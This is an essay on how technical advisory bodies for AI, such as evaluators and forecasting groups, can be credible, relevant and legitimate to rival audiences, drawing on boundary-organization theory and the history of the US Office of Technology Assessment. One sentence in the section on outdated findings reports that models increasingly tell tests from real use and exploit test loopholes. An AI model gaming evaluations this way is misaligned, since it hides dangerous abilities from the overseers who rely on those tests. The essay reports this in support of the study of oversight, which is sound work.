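# Designing credible technical advisory bodies for AI between science and politics

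## What technical advisory bodies do and whom they must convince

A technical advisory body gives decision makers technical findings but does not make the political decision. Such bodies have existed since at least 1863, when the US Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences and required it to investigate "any subject of science or art" whenever a government department asked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress itself until 1995. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) counts 916 federal advisory committees in the United States in 2006 and 47 expert panels at the World Health Organization in 2014. By its definition, these committees are all groups of people with relevant expertise who advise a decision maker mainly on the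 basis of research evidence.

A new and varied set of organizations does this work for AI. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has CAISI, a small center in the Commerce Department. Others include private evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, international panels of scientists, and groups that collect forecasts from experts.

An advisory body, unlike a regulator, cannot order a company to do something or forbid it. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (renamed in 2025), it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Unlike an advisory body, a lobby starts from what its client wants and looks for evidence that supports it. A research institute may be as honest as any advisory body, but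 it picks its own questions, answers mainly to other researchers and rarely has to finish before a vote.

In practice these categories overlap. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization but is part of a ministry. Advice can also come close to decision-making. Some bodies recommend a course of action, while others only describe the research. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, for example, summarizes research for members of parliament without telling them what to do. Groux and colleagues see risks in both approaches, because decision makers may find little use in advice that gives no direction and may resent advisers who give too much.

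### Evaluations and forecasts

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. For example, the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of trial. The first was a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute's staff estimate would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared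 with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. So the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones, which is probably what a minister would most like to know.

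An AI forecast is a statement about the future of AI that has a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

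Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as the forecast event, because the question was about restrictions on release and Anthropic had already released the models. Users of a forecast therefore need to read the rule for what counts as well as the probability. A single forecast of 50% cannot turn out right or wrong, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts.

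### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Whether anyone acts on an evaluation or a forecast depends on how its audience perceives it. The usual terms for this come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study of how scientific advice fared in water management, farming research, climate forecasting and fisheries. Credibility is whether an audience thinks the information is technically sound. Relevance ("salience" in the paper) is whether the information bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time to be used. Legitimacy is whether an audience thinks the process was fair and considered the audience's concerns.

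All three are judgments that an audience makes, so readers of the same document can disagree about whether it has any of them. Few politicians can check a technical result themselves, so they tend to judge credibility by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organization has been right before.

Suppose a government evaluator tests whether a new model helps amateurs break into the control systems of water utilities. Its staff run the tests many times, and outside specialists repeat them and get the same results. Legislators receive the report two weeks before they vote on a bill that would require such tests for every new model. Nobody disputes the numbers or their relevance to the vote. Then a newspaper reveals that the minister behind the bill picked the scenario, and that the evaluator refused the minority party's request to test how much the model helps the utilities' defenders.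 The minority party ignores the report when it votes. This is not unreasonable from its position, because the other side chose what to test, even though the numbers may be right. The report was credible and relevant but lacked legitimacy. If the process had been fair but the report had arrived a month late, it would have lacked relevance instead.

Cash and colleagues give examples of both failures. The Global Biodiversity Assessment went largely unread by the governments it was written for, because its scientists had asked questions that were of little interest to them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned the whole exercise because so few of their own scientists were involved. The researchers infer that advice must meet some minimum on all three counts with several audiences at once. They do not specify the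 minimum, and they expect it to vary by issue. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal version of the argument, more cautiously describes efforts that raise all three together as "more likely to be effective".

Theorists use the term "boundary organizations" for bodies that involve scientists and politicians and answer to both. But whatever a body's structure, the audiences for AI findings want quite different things.

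### The audiences

A majority party promoting a bill benefits if the advisory body finds that the problem is real, and loses if it finds that the problem is small or the remedy useless. The reverse is roughly true for the minority. The minority also tends to have less say over the body's budget and agenda, so it has more reason to worry about which questions the body takes up. Either party can resist a finding it dislikes without refuting it, by pointing to disagreement among scientists or by attacking the adviser. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes in *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* that once-private debates among scientists are now public disputes, which interested parties can use "to confirm or deny entrenched positions". The Congressional Research Service records that critics of OTA called some of its reports biased and said it served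 only a narrow constituency in Congress.

A finding can give presidents and ministers early warning, and grounds for a decision that might otherwise look arbitrary. It can also show publicly that they acted too late, or reveal information they would rather keep from foreign adversaries. Unlike the other audiences, they can often intervene, since many evaluators sit inside their own departments. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the US evaluator to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026). The Associated Press reported that by November the evaluator had no permanent leader (ABC News, 2026) and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026).

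Rival governments want to know what each other's AI systems can do and whether anyone's safeguards work. But a published finding also shows who is ahead, and a harsh evaluation of a foreign company's model can look like trade policy. A government may reasonably ask whether evaluators in another country would publish the same result about one of their own country's leading companies. For the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took comments from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The countries they list include China but not the United States.

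Advisory bodies must convince AI companies, which are also the parties they judge. An outside finding can give a company's claims credibility that the company can't supply itself. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, recounts that Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, and that skeptics accused the company of exaggerating. An evaluator with no product to sell is better placed to settle such a dispute. But outside evaluation also exposes a company to the risk of delay, the loss of trade secrets, an unflattering comparison with a competitor, and perhaps a government order like the one of June 2026.

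Advisory bodies must also convince the public, which bears the harm if a body misses a danger and forgoes useful products if it raises a false alarm. The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are, but it also considers a major disaster less likely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in a survey from April and May 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts. In the institute's next survey, the public put the chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) at 35%, while the median expert put it at 62%. A body that only reassured people, or only warned them, would address just one of these beliefs.

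### What makes AI harder than most subjects

Much of this would hold for pesticides or nuclear power, but with AI, companies hold the models and much of the evidence about them. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Outsiders now see more, but often on the company's terms. In the fall of 2026 METR studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had kept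 the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they cannot see.

Findings also become outdated within months. About a month after the first results on Mythos Preview, the British institute tested a newer version. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded even that faster trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

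Forecasts become outdated just as quickly. In the spring 2026 survey, Forecasting Research asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. Part of the difficulty, as Bengio and colleagues warn, is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Critics found OTA too slow for Congress even on subjects that changed more slowly than AI.

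Experts also disagree about the largest risks, and evaluations of present models cannot settle the matter. Forecasting Research asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill more than 10% of the people alive. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The pace of progress is also disputed, and Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that it will slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could reach that size. Such disagreement makes advisers easier to discredit, but waiting for it to be resolved carries risks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may lock in measures that do not work and late action may leave people exposed.

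### What kinds of evidence there are

There is little direct evidence on how to design a body that copes with all this. Groux and colleagues concede that the study of advisory committees is at an early stage and that little is known about what makes one effective. The rest of the evidence has to come from several other sources.

Theory and the case studies behind it give reasons why advice might succeed or fail, but not how often each reason applies. The history of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) covers one advisory body from founding to closure, with records of its budgets and disputes. But it is a single case, and the reasons opponents gave in 1995 may not be why they voted as they did. Comparing OTA with its successors in Congress and other parliaments helps to distinguish the features that mattered from those that were incidental, but only up to a point, because parliaments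 differ in many ways besides their advisers.

Researchers can count cases in statistical studies and change one factor at a time in experiments, neither of which they can do with histories. But these methods usually measure something narrow, such as whether a document cites a report or whether a volunteer trusts it. The conduct of today's AI evaluators and panels is the most directly relevant evidence, but it covers only a few years, companies and governments keep part of it confidential, and some of it rests on what unnamed officials told reporters. Anyone can score forecasters' predictions against events, but a good score supports their credibility and does little for their relevance or legitimacy. Questions about next year also resolve long before questions about 2100, so forecasts of the largest risks will be scored last.

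## The theory of organizations that stand between science and politics

In the simplest model of scientific advice, scientists establish the facts free from politicians' influence, review one another's work and deliver a report. Politicians then decide what to do about it. Cash and colleagues describe an extreme version in which research is "walled off" from politics, and most later theorists reject it. But the model has lasted for good reasons.

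Voters can remove politicians but not scientists. If scientists only report facts and politicians make all the choices, voters know whom to blame for a bad choice. Separating the two roles also helps people who cannot check a technical result themselves, because they can more easily see whether a minister picked the scientists than whether the scientists' statistics are sound. Separation works well when people agree on what they want and lack only a fact. A town that wants to know whether there is lead in its water needs a competent laboratory and would gain little from negotiating over the test.

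Problems arise when the findings depend on choices that are not purely technical, such as which dangers to study, what to assume where evidence is lacking, and how much evidence is enough. For example, if an AI model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the evaluator must decide whether to call that a dangerous capability, and the answer depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

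### Where the line goes

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science when they want something from the public, a practice he called "boundary work". He did this instead of searching, as philosophers had, for a property that all science and only science has.

One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public money and teaching posts for scientists. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observable facts when his rivals were the clergy. When they were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to many Britons to owe little to science, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, and argued that good policy needed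 more fundamental research. But the Board preferred its engineers' advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

A 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences is closer to the work of a modern advisory body. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at a meeting of optical engineers. The Academy's panel replied that universities do basic research, that military technology leaked mostly through other routes, and that the government should leave university research unrestricted. The panel separated basic from applied research when it argued against controls, but in the same report it connected the two, hinting that universities needed more money because basic research leads to new military and industrial technology.

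Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith, since research really is both things. But the case shows that a panel can draw the line in more than one place, and that its choice helps some people and hurts others. The same is true when an advisory body declares one question technical and another political, as Britain's AI Safety Institute did when it announced that it would test systems but not designate any as safe.

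None of this refutes the simple model. A voting age of 18 is also a convention, and it works because everyone knows the rule and nobody renegotiates it at each election. A firm convention about what advisers may address might work the same way.

Sheila Jasanoff's research on American regulators gives reasons to doubt this, at least where the science is new. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) follows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through its first two decades. President Nixon proposed the agency in 1970 to reduce pollution that people could already observe. Congress soon asked it to prevent future harm as well, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that it could act without scientific certainty. The agency therefore had to estimate the effects of very small doses with new and disputed methods. It had to decide, for instance, how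 to determine a rat's exposure to formaldehyde.

In ordinary research, scientists settle such questions among themselves over time. EPA often had to choose before they had done so, in open proceedings where industry and environmental groups could contest every choice. The agency struggled to avoid giving the impression that policy came first and science second. It increasingly defended its science by citing the procedures behind it rather than the truth of the findings. Jasanoff argues that this left a painful mismatch between the public's continued desire for knowledge free of politics and the agency's daily practice, which mixed the two. AI evaluators are in a similar position today because they have to pick tests before their field has agreed on methods.

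In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advise regulatory agencies, Jasanoff argues that advisers and officials can work out together which questions the advisers will take on and what evidence will be good enough. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, summarizes the lesson of this research: blurring the line between science and politics can lead to more productive policy than deliberately separating the two. But Guston also warns that if the line can always move, politicians may start to treat scientific findings as bargaining positions, and scientists may start to present political choices as technical results.

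### Guston's boundary organization

David Guston, a scholar of science policy, therefore asked what could keep the line between science and politics stable when it is open to negotiation. His answer, in *Between Politics and Science* (2000), starts with a model from economics, in which a principal wants something done but cannot do it, and an agent can. Congress, for example, cannot do biology, so it pays biologists. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does, and may also want something different.

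This creates two problems. "Adverse selection" arises before the work begins, when the principal cannot tell which agent is suitable. A legislature that knows little about AI might appoint advisers who sound authoritative but understand it poorly, or who share the outlook of the companies they are to judge. "Moral hazard" arises once the work has begun, when the agent can neglect the task without the principal noticing. The advisers might study whatever interests them, or slant their findings to please a future employer.

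In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that it could not directly control research by law, because researchers constantly have to change their plans. After the Second World War, politicians and scientists tacitly agreed that honest and useful research would follow if scientists governed themselves. According to Guston, this agreement began to break down in the late 1970s, and politicians looked for other ways to make sure the research they funded was honest and useful.

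A boundary organization is an agent with principals on both sides. Guston has three criteria for one:

- Scientists and politicians both take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
- The organization keeps "distinct lines of accountability" to each group, in the words of *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary*.
- It gives people a place to make and use "boundary objects", which are things that both sides can use for their own purposes. A water manager on Guam can use a climate forecast to allocate water, for example, and a scientist can use the same forecast to study the climate.

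Guston's own case is the technology transfer office of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, describes a moral hazard in which politicians wanted discoveries in NIH's own laboratories to lead to products, but could not easily tell whether the researchers were trying. They responded with incentives for innovation that they could measure, such as a share of the royalties for inventors. This moved the line between politics and science, because commercial value became partly the scientists' concern.

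The office turned potential quarrels about the purpose of public research into small, routine decisions about particular inventions. When a researcher reported an invention, the staff could seek a patent and license it to a company. Politicians got patents and licenses they could count, while scientists got income and practical help without having to sell their inventions themselves.

In this theory, answering to both researchers and politicians makes an organization more stable, because each side needs the other's cooperation and so has a reason to put up with its influence. If the office cared only about revenue, researchers might stop reporting inventions, and the politicians' numbers would fall. If it cared only about the researchers' convenience, Congress could replace it, and the researchers would lose a useful service.

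This works only if one organization can give both sides what they want. A new patent can please Congress and the inventor at once, but a finding that a proposed AI law is unnecessary pleases one party and annoys the other. Such an organization rarely has a single political principal, and the political scientist Bruce Bimber built a theory of neutrality on the problem of serving several. Guston himself offered the general theory as a hypothesis based on a single office.

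Later evidence suggests that the right structure is not enough. In *Keeping expertise in its place*, Boswell compares the Food Standards Agency and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, two British bodies that the same government set up after similar crises in the 1990s and placed under the same department. The food agency, created after the scandal over "mad cow disease" in British beef, had a legal duty to publish its advice, a board on which the food industry could hold only a minority of seats, and almost unanimous support from those involved. It still slowly lost powers, while the health institute consolidated its position. Boswell concludes that there is "no simple institutional fix", because scientists, companies or politicians can resist or wear down an arrangement that no longer suits them.

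### Four sets of cases

Cash and colleagues asked what makes such arrangements work. They reviewed earlier research, held workshops with practitioners and studied four fields in detail.

The first was water on the US Great Plains, where farmers have been pumping too much from a shared aquifer. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and the county's agricultural adviser have brought farmers, officials and scientists together since the 1970s to build computer models of the aquifer. Farmers and officials ask the questions, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists do the modeling and submit it for peer review, and the district's technicians measure the wells. Several districts in Texas had no such connections. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to limit pumping but lacked the information to persuade local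 people that limits were worthwhile.

Forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, show a similar contrast between the Pacific islands and southern Africa. A center founded in 1994 for Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands met regularly with water managers, farmers and fishers, and used local measurements. It could predict how rainfall would change on one side of an island or how much water would flow in a particular stream. Southern Africa had no such center. An institute in New York tried to fill part of the gap but struggled as an outsider, and local farmers received forecasts late or did not know how to interpret them.

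In crop breeding, scientists had kept farmers out of their trials because they feared mixed methods would damage their credibility. The experiments were sound, but the crops lacked qualities farmers wanted, such as good taste and a long storage life. An international maize and wheat center was trying ways to share the work, though it was too early to know the results.

Fisheries had the worst record. Coastal countries extended their control to 200 miles offshore around 1980, and many people expected scientific estimates of fish stocks to end overfishing. Two decades later, there was little evidence that overfishing had fallen significantly in most of these waters. Before the cod collapsed off Newfoundland, scientists counted the offshore fleet's catches but had no comparable way to include inshore fishermen's reports that their catches were falling. The inshore fishermen also distrusted the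 scientific committee because it was part of the fisheries ministry. This gives the simple model some support, since they might have found a committee more independent of the ministry easier to believe.

### Thresholds and tensions

Cash and colleagues infer from these cases that each attribute has a minimum, or threshold, for each audience. If so, a high score on one attribute does not make up for a failure on another. Suppose, for example, that legislators score two advisory bodies from 0 to 10 on each attribute and ignore any body that scores below 5 on any of them.

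| Audience | Body | Credibility | Relevance | Legitimacy | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority party | A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 | Ignores it |
| Minority party | B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Uses it |
| Majority party | A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.0 | Uses it |
| Majority party | B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.3 | Ignores it |

The minority gives body A a 3 for legitimacy because the majority chose its questions. The minority uses only body B, although body A has the higher average. The majority likes body A and finds body B less relevant, because B has spent the year on questions the minority raised. Each party now has a body it trusts, but neither body can settle an argument between the parties.

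Suppose that body B takes up one of the majority's questions. Its relevance to the majority rises from 4 to 5, and its legitimacy with the minority falls from 6 to 5, so it just passes with both. If its legitimacy had fallen to 4, it would have lost the minority as an audience while gaining the majority.

A body that must be credible, relevant and legitimate to two audiences has six conditions to meet, and with five audiences it has 15. If it had a 95% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all 15 only 46% of the time. But the conditions are not independent. Cash and colleagues note that people are more inclined to find information credible, relevant or legitimate when others already do, so success or failure with one audience may make the same result more likely with the next.

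The example also assumes a sharp cutoff, which the cases do not establish. If audiences instead weigh the attributes against each other, excellent credibility could partly make up for doubtful legitimacy, and body A might be the better design.

The attributes also affect one another. When politicians help set the questions, the answers are more relevant, but the science can look political. Isolating the scientists has the opposite effects. Wider participation can make a process fairer but draw a study away from the question that one audience needed answered. Some measures improve all the attributes, however. Local measurements made the Pacific forecasts more accurate and gave the islanders who supplied them more reason to see the process as fair.

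*Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* compares types of policy trial, including "boundary experiments", which cross the line between science and policy. The researchers expected boundary experiments to have high legitimacy but only medium credibility, between 3 and 4. The experiments scored 4.3 for legitimacy and 4.5 for credibility, against averages of 3.8 and 4.2 for all types. This is weak evidence, with only 15 observations of boundary experiments, but it suggests that advisers do not always have to give up credibility to gain legitimacy.

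Cash and colleagues see managing these tensions as the main work of a boundary organization. It has to convene people who would not otherwise meet and translate between them, for instance by explaining a probability to a farmer or a farmer's needs to a plant breeder. It also has to mediate, which includes deciding what may cross the boundary between science and politics. In Nebraska, farmers helped choose the questions, but the scientists kept control of the research. An AI evaluator could likewise let a company point out that a test was set up incorrectly without letting it choose the passing score.

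### Honest brokers and partisan experts

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, focuses more on what advisers offer than on how their organizations work. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguishes four roles. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and leaves their use to others, and a "science arbiter" answers factual questions from decision makers. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action. An "honest broker" sets out a range of options and their likely effects, and leaves the choice to politicians.

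Pielke thinks arbiters are useful when people share a goal, as with the town's water. When values conflict, he fears "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present their political preferences as if science required them. An honest broker avoids this by widening the range of options. Guston quotes an older version of the idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who compared the public to a very rich man who cannot supervise all his affairs and must "compel his agents to define his options".

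An organization can stand between science and politics by training scientists. *Boundary spanning at the science–policy interface* describes COMPASS, an American organization that makes no direct policy recommendations. It coaches scientists so that, when a politician asks "what should we do?", they can explain the scientific evidence on different choices.

But somebody still has to write the list of options. For a dangerous AI model, the list might include a delay, release to a few vetted users, and full release with monitoring. Whether it also includes a permanent ban or no action may matter more than any estimate of each option's effects. An honest broker therefore needs a fair process as much as any other adviser.

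Pluralists doubt that democracy needs a neutral adviser. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) that many participants who pursue their own ends and adjust to one another can produce more sensible policy than a central coordinator. Applied to expertise, this means that each political party, company and campaign group brings its own experts, who have a strong incentive to look for the other side's mistakes. Legislators know whom each expert works for and can take that into account. But a single official adviser may be wrong or captured, with no rival to expose it.

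EPA's history partly supports both sides of this argument. Critics found real weaknesses in the agency's work. One of its consultants had studied chromosome damage without a proper control group, and in 1980 a National Research Council committee found that its pesticide office was calculating cancer risks more precisely than the evidence allowed. But Jasanoff describes how the same adversarial process made it hard for the agency to appear neutral even when its science was defensible.

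Competition between experts also requires each side to have access to the evidence and the money to study it. A minority party cannot hire an expert to test an AI model if only the developer's staff may use it. A neutral evaluator with good access could publish results for partisan experts to argue over, so pluralists may need such a body more than they think.

### How well the theory holds up

Heink and colleagues (2015) objected that the meanings of credibility, relevance and legitimacy shift from one study to the next. Examples are easy to find. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* attributes to Cash and colleagues a framework of "quality, relevance, and legitimacy", but quality is not the same as credibility, since an audience may distrust good work.

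The original definitions also overlap, because according to Cash and colleagues, audiences judge both credibility and legitimacy partly by who took part. When the inshore fishermen of Newfoundland rejected the cod estimates, they doubted both the numbers and the fairness of the process, so it is hard to say whether the scientists missed the threshold for credibility or the one for legitimacy.

A more serious problem is that the theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Nobody has said in advance how high each attribute must be, so a researcher can nearly always find one that fell short if politicians ignore a report, and can conclude that all three were high enough if they use it. People may also come to regard a body as credible and fair once it is influential, which would reverse the theory's cause and effect. A proper test would score a group of advisory bodies on the three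 attributes before finding out which ones decision makers listened to.

Some writers nevertheless treat the theory as established. *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report for the British Academy by Oliver and Pearce, cites the journal version of Cash's argument, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, for the claim that the three attributes "determine" whether evidence gets used. That claim is stronger than the journal article's own wording. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice*, a study of a Baltic Sea project, is more cautious. Honesty and trust came up repeatedly in the study, but it describes exactly how trust forms and breaks down as largely unknown.

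Polarization could be a deeper difficulty for the theory, which assumes that people look at the process and then decide whether to accept the result. Strong partisans may instead call a process unfair because they dislike the result, and then a fairer process would not win them over. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, asked whether the framework remains useful in a "post-truth world" and tentatively concluded that it does. An independent test would be more persuasive, since Cash was the lead author of the original study.

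It is also uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Nebraska's farmers mostly wanted the aquifer model to be right, because they could lose their water if it was wrong. The participants had decades to get to know one another. On the Pacific islands, everyone could see within months whether the rain had come. By contrast, AI companies may benefit when an evaluator misses a problem, the systems change every few months, and nobody can easily check a warning about a disaster that has not happened.

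Fisheries are a closer match. Fishermen hold much of the data, have money at stake in the result and disagree among themselves, and governments have their own reasons to prefer a high estimate of fish stocks. Advice also had the least success in this field. Cash and colleagues report that Canada later opened its assessments to more participants and that early interviews suggested gains in both credibility and legitimacy, but this reform came after the cod had collapsed.

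## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to study new technologies for the committees of both chambers, and it began work in earnest in early 1974. OTA had to serve two political parties that often wanted different things.

### Why Congress wanted its own advisers

In the 1960s Congress had to vote on a moon program, a supersonic airliner and a defense against nuclear missiles. Much of what it knew about them came from the agencies that wanted funding for them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought up a program and would spend its budget. In the 1972 House debate, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, Representative Charles Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the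 executive agencies".

Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who first proposed the office, wanted Congress to practice "technology assessment", the study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, early enough to steer its development. Some industry leaders suspected regulation in disguise, and critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Daddario and his allies then put more emphasis on the information Congress would gain. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concludes that the wish for advice independent of the executive branch was the main reason Congress created OTA.

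Some members thought existing agencies could do the job. H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, called the proposal "one more boondoggling board". Mosher replied that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, looked at decisions only after they were made, and that the Library of Congress had no experience with this kind of work.

The sharpest argument was about who would control the office. The original bill proposed a board of four legislators, four members of the public chosen by the president, the heads of two congressional agencies and the office's director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, said the president could influence seven of these eleven members. At his urging, the House changed the board to ten legislators, six from the majority party and four from the minority, and passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favor, while Republicans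 split 76 to 79. Later negotiations with the Senate produced the equal division between the parties for which OTA became known.

### What the act set up

The final act gave OTA a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years, could dismiss the director early, and set OTA's policies. An advisory council, made up of ten members of the public and the heads of two other congressional agencies, could comment on OTA's work when the board asked.

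A full study could start only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director initiated it after consulting the board. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The minority therefore had to go through a chair from the other party or through the board, where neither party could outvote the other.

OTA was not independent at first, despite the equal seats on its board. Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chair, proposed the first study to settle a dispute before his health subcommittee. It examined whether generic drugs could replace branded ones. The board went ahead without waiting for the advisory council, which was due to meet a month later. The council's chairman resigned in 1975. In 1977 Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, left the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. OTA's second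 director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of topics that OTA considered important, but committee chairs on the board saw it as a threat to their own requests. Peterson stayed about a year.

In a 1994 talk reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, Peter Blair, an assistant director of OTA, said that the board helped appoint staff and involved itself directly in studies in the agency's early years. By the late 1970s, he said, board members had accepted that legislators' offices should not choose the staff or the outside panels. Blair considered this change crucial to OTA's reputation for objectivity. If so, the equal representation that the act required on the board was not enough without a later, informal agreement to limit the board's role.

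Two other provisions matter to anyone using OTA as a model for AI. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information, statistics and technical help it asked for, but companies did not. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, although it never did. In the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair explains that when an agency was reluctant to share its data, OTA turned to board members, many of whom chaired powerful committees and could threaten a subpoena of their own.

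The act also forbade OTA to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". OTA could collect and judge other people's tests, or pay a contractor to run them, but it could not build up a testing staff. This limited OTA only slightly when federal agencies and their laboratories held much of the evidence. With AI, companies hold the models, so an adviser with OTA's powers would need their cooperation, a subpoena or a contractor with access before it could check any claim about what a model can do.

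### From request to release

Before a committee formally requested a full study, OTA's staff typically talked with committee staff about what Congress would soon need, and sometimes suggested topics. A Senate aide told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies (Warner, 1984, *Reassessing the Office of Technology*). According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, the chair and the senior minority member of a committee usually made the request together. OTA's staff then checked whether interest in the topic was broad and bipartisan, and whether the office had the people to do the work.

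The director then sent the board a proposal. The board considered whether the issue was of national importance, whether the technology might soon have large or irreversible effects, and whether OTA could add something that others could not. Board meetings averaged less than an hour, and members usually approved proposals by acclamation, because OTA's staff had already settled disagreements with the members' aides.

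A small team then started work with an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, which typically included scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches, point out missing evidence and criticize drafts. OTA deliberately chose people who disagreed and did not ask them to reach a consensus. Blair reasoned that if experts could have agreed on a course of action, Congress probably would not have needed the study. Panel members could object before publication, but none had a veto, because OTA alone was responsible for the text.

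OTA's founders had expected contractors to write most of the reports. The contractors' early reports were too technical for congressional staff, so OTA's own staff took over the writing, and contractors supplied data analysis and case studies. As many as 100 outside reviewers, including government agencies and interested companies, commented on each draft. The OTA team decided which criticisms to accept. The director sent the board the final version with a memo listing the panelists, the contractors, the main criticisms and OTA's replies, so board members could see which objections the team had rejected.

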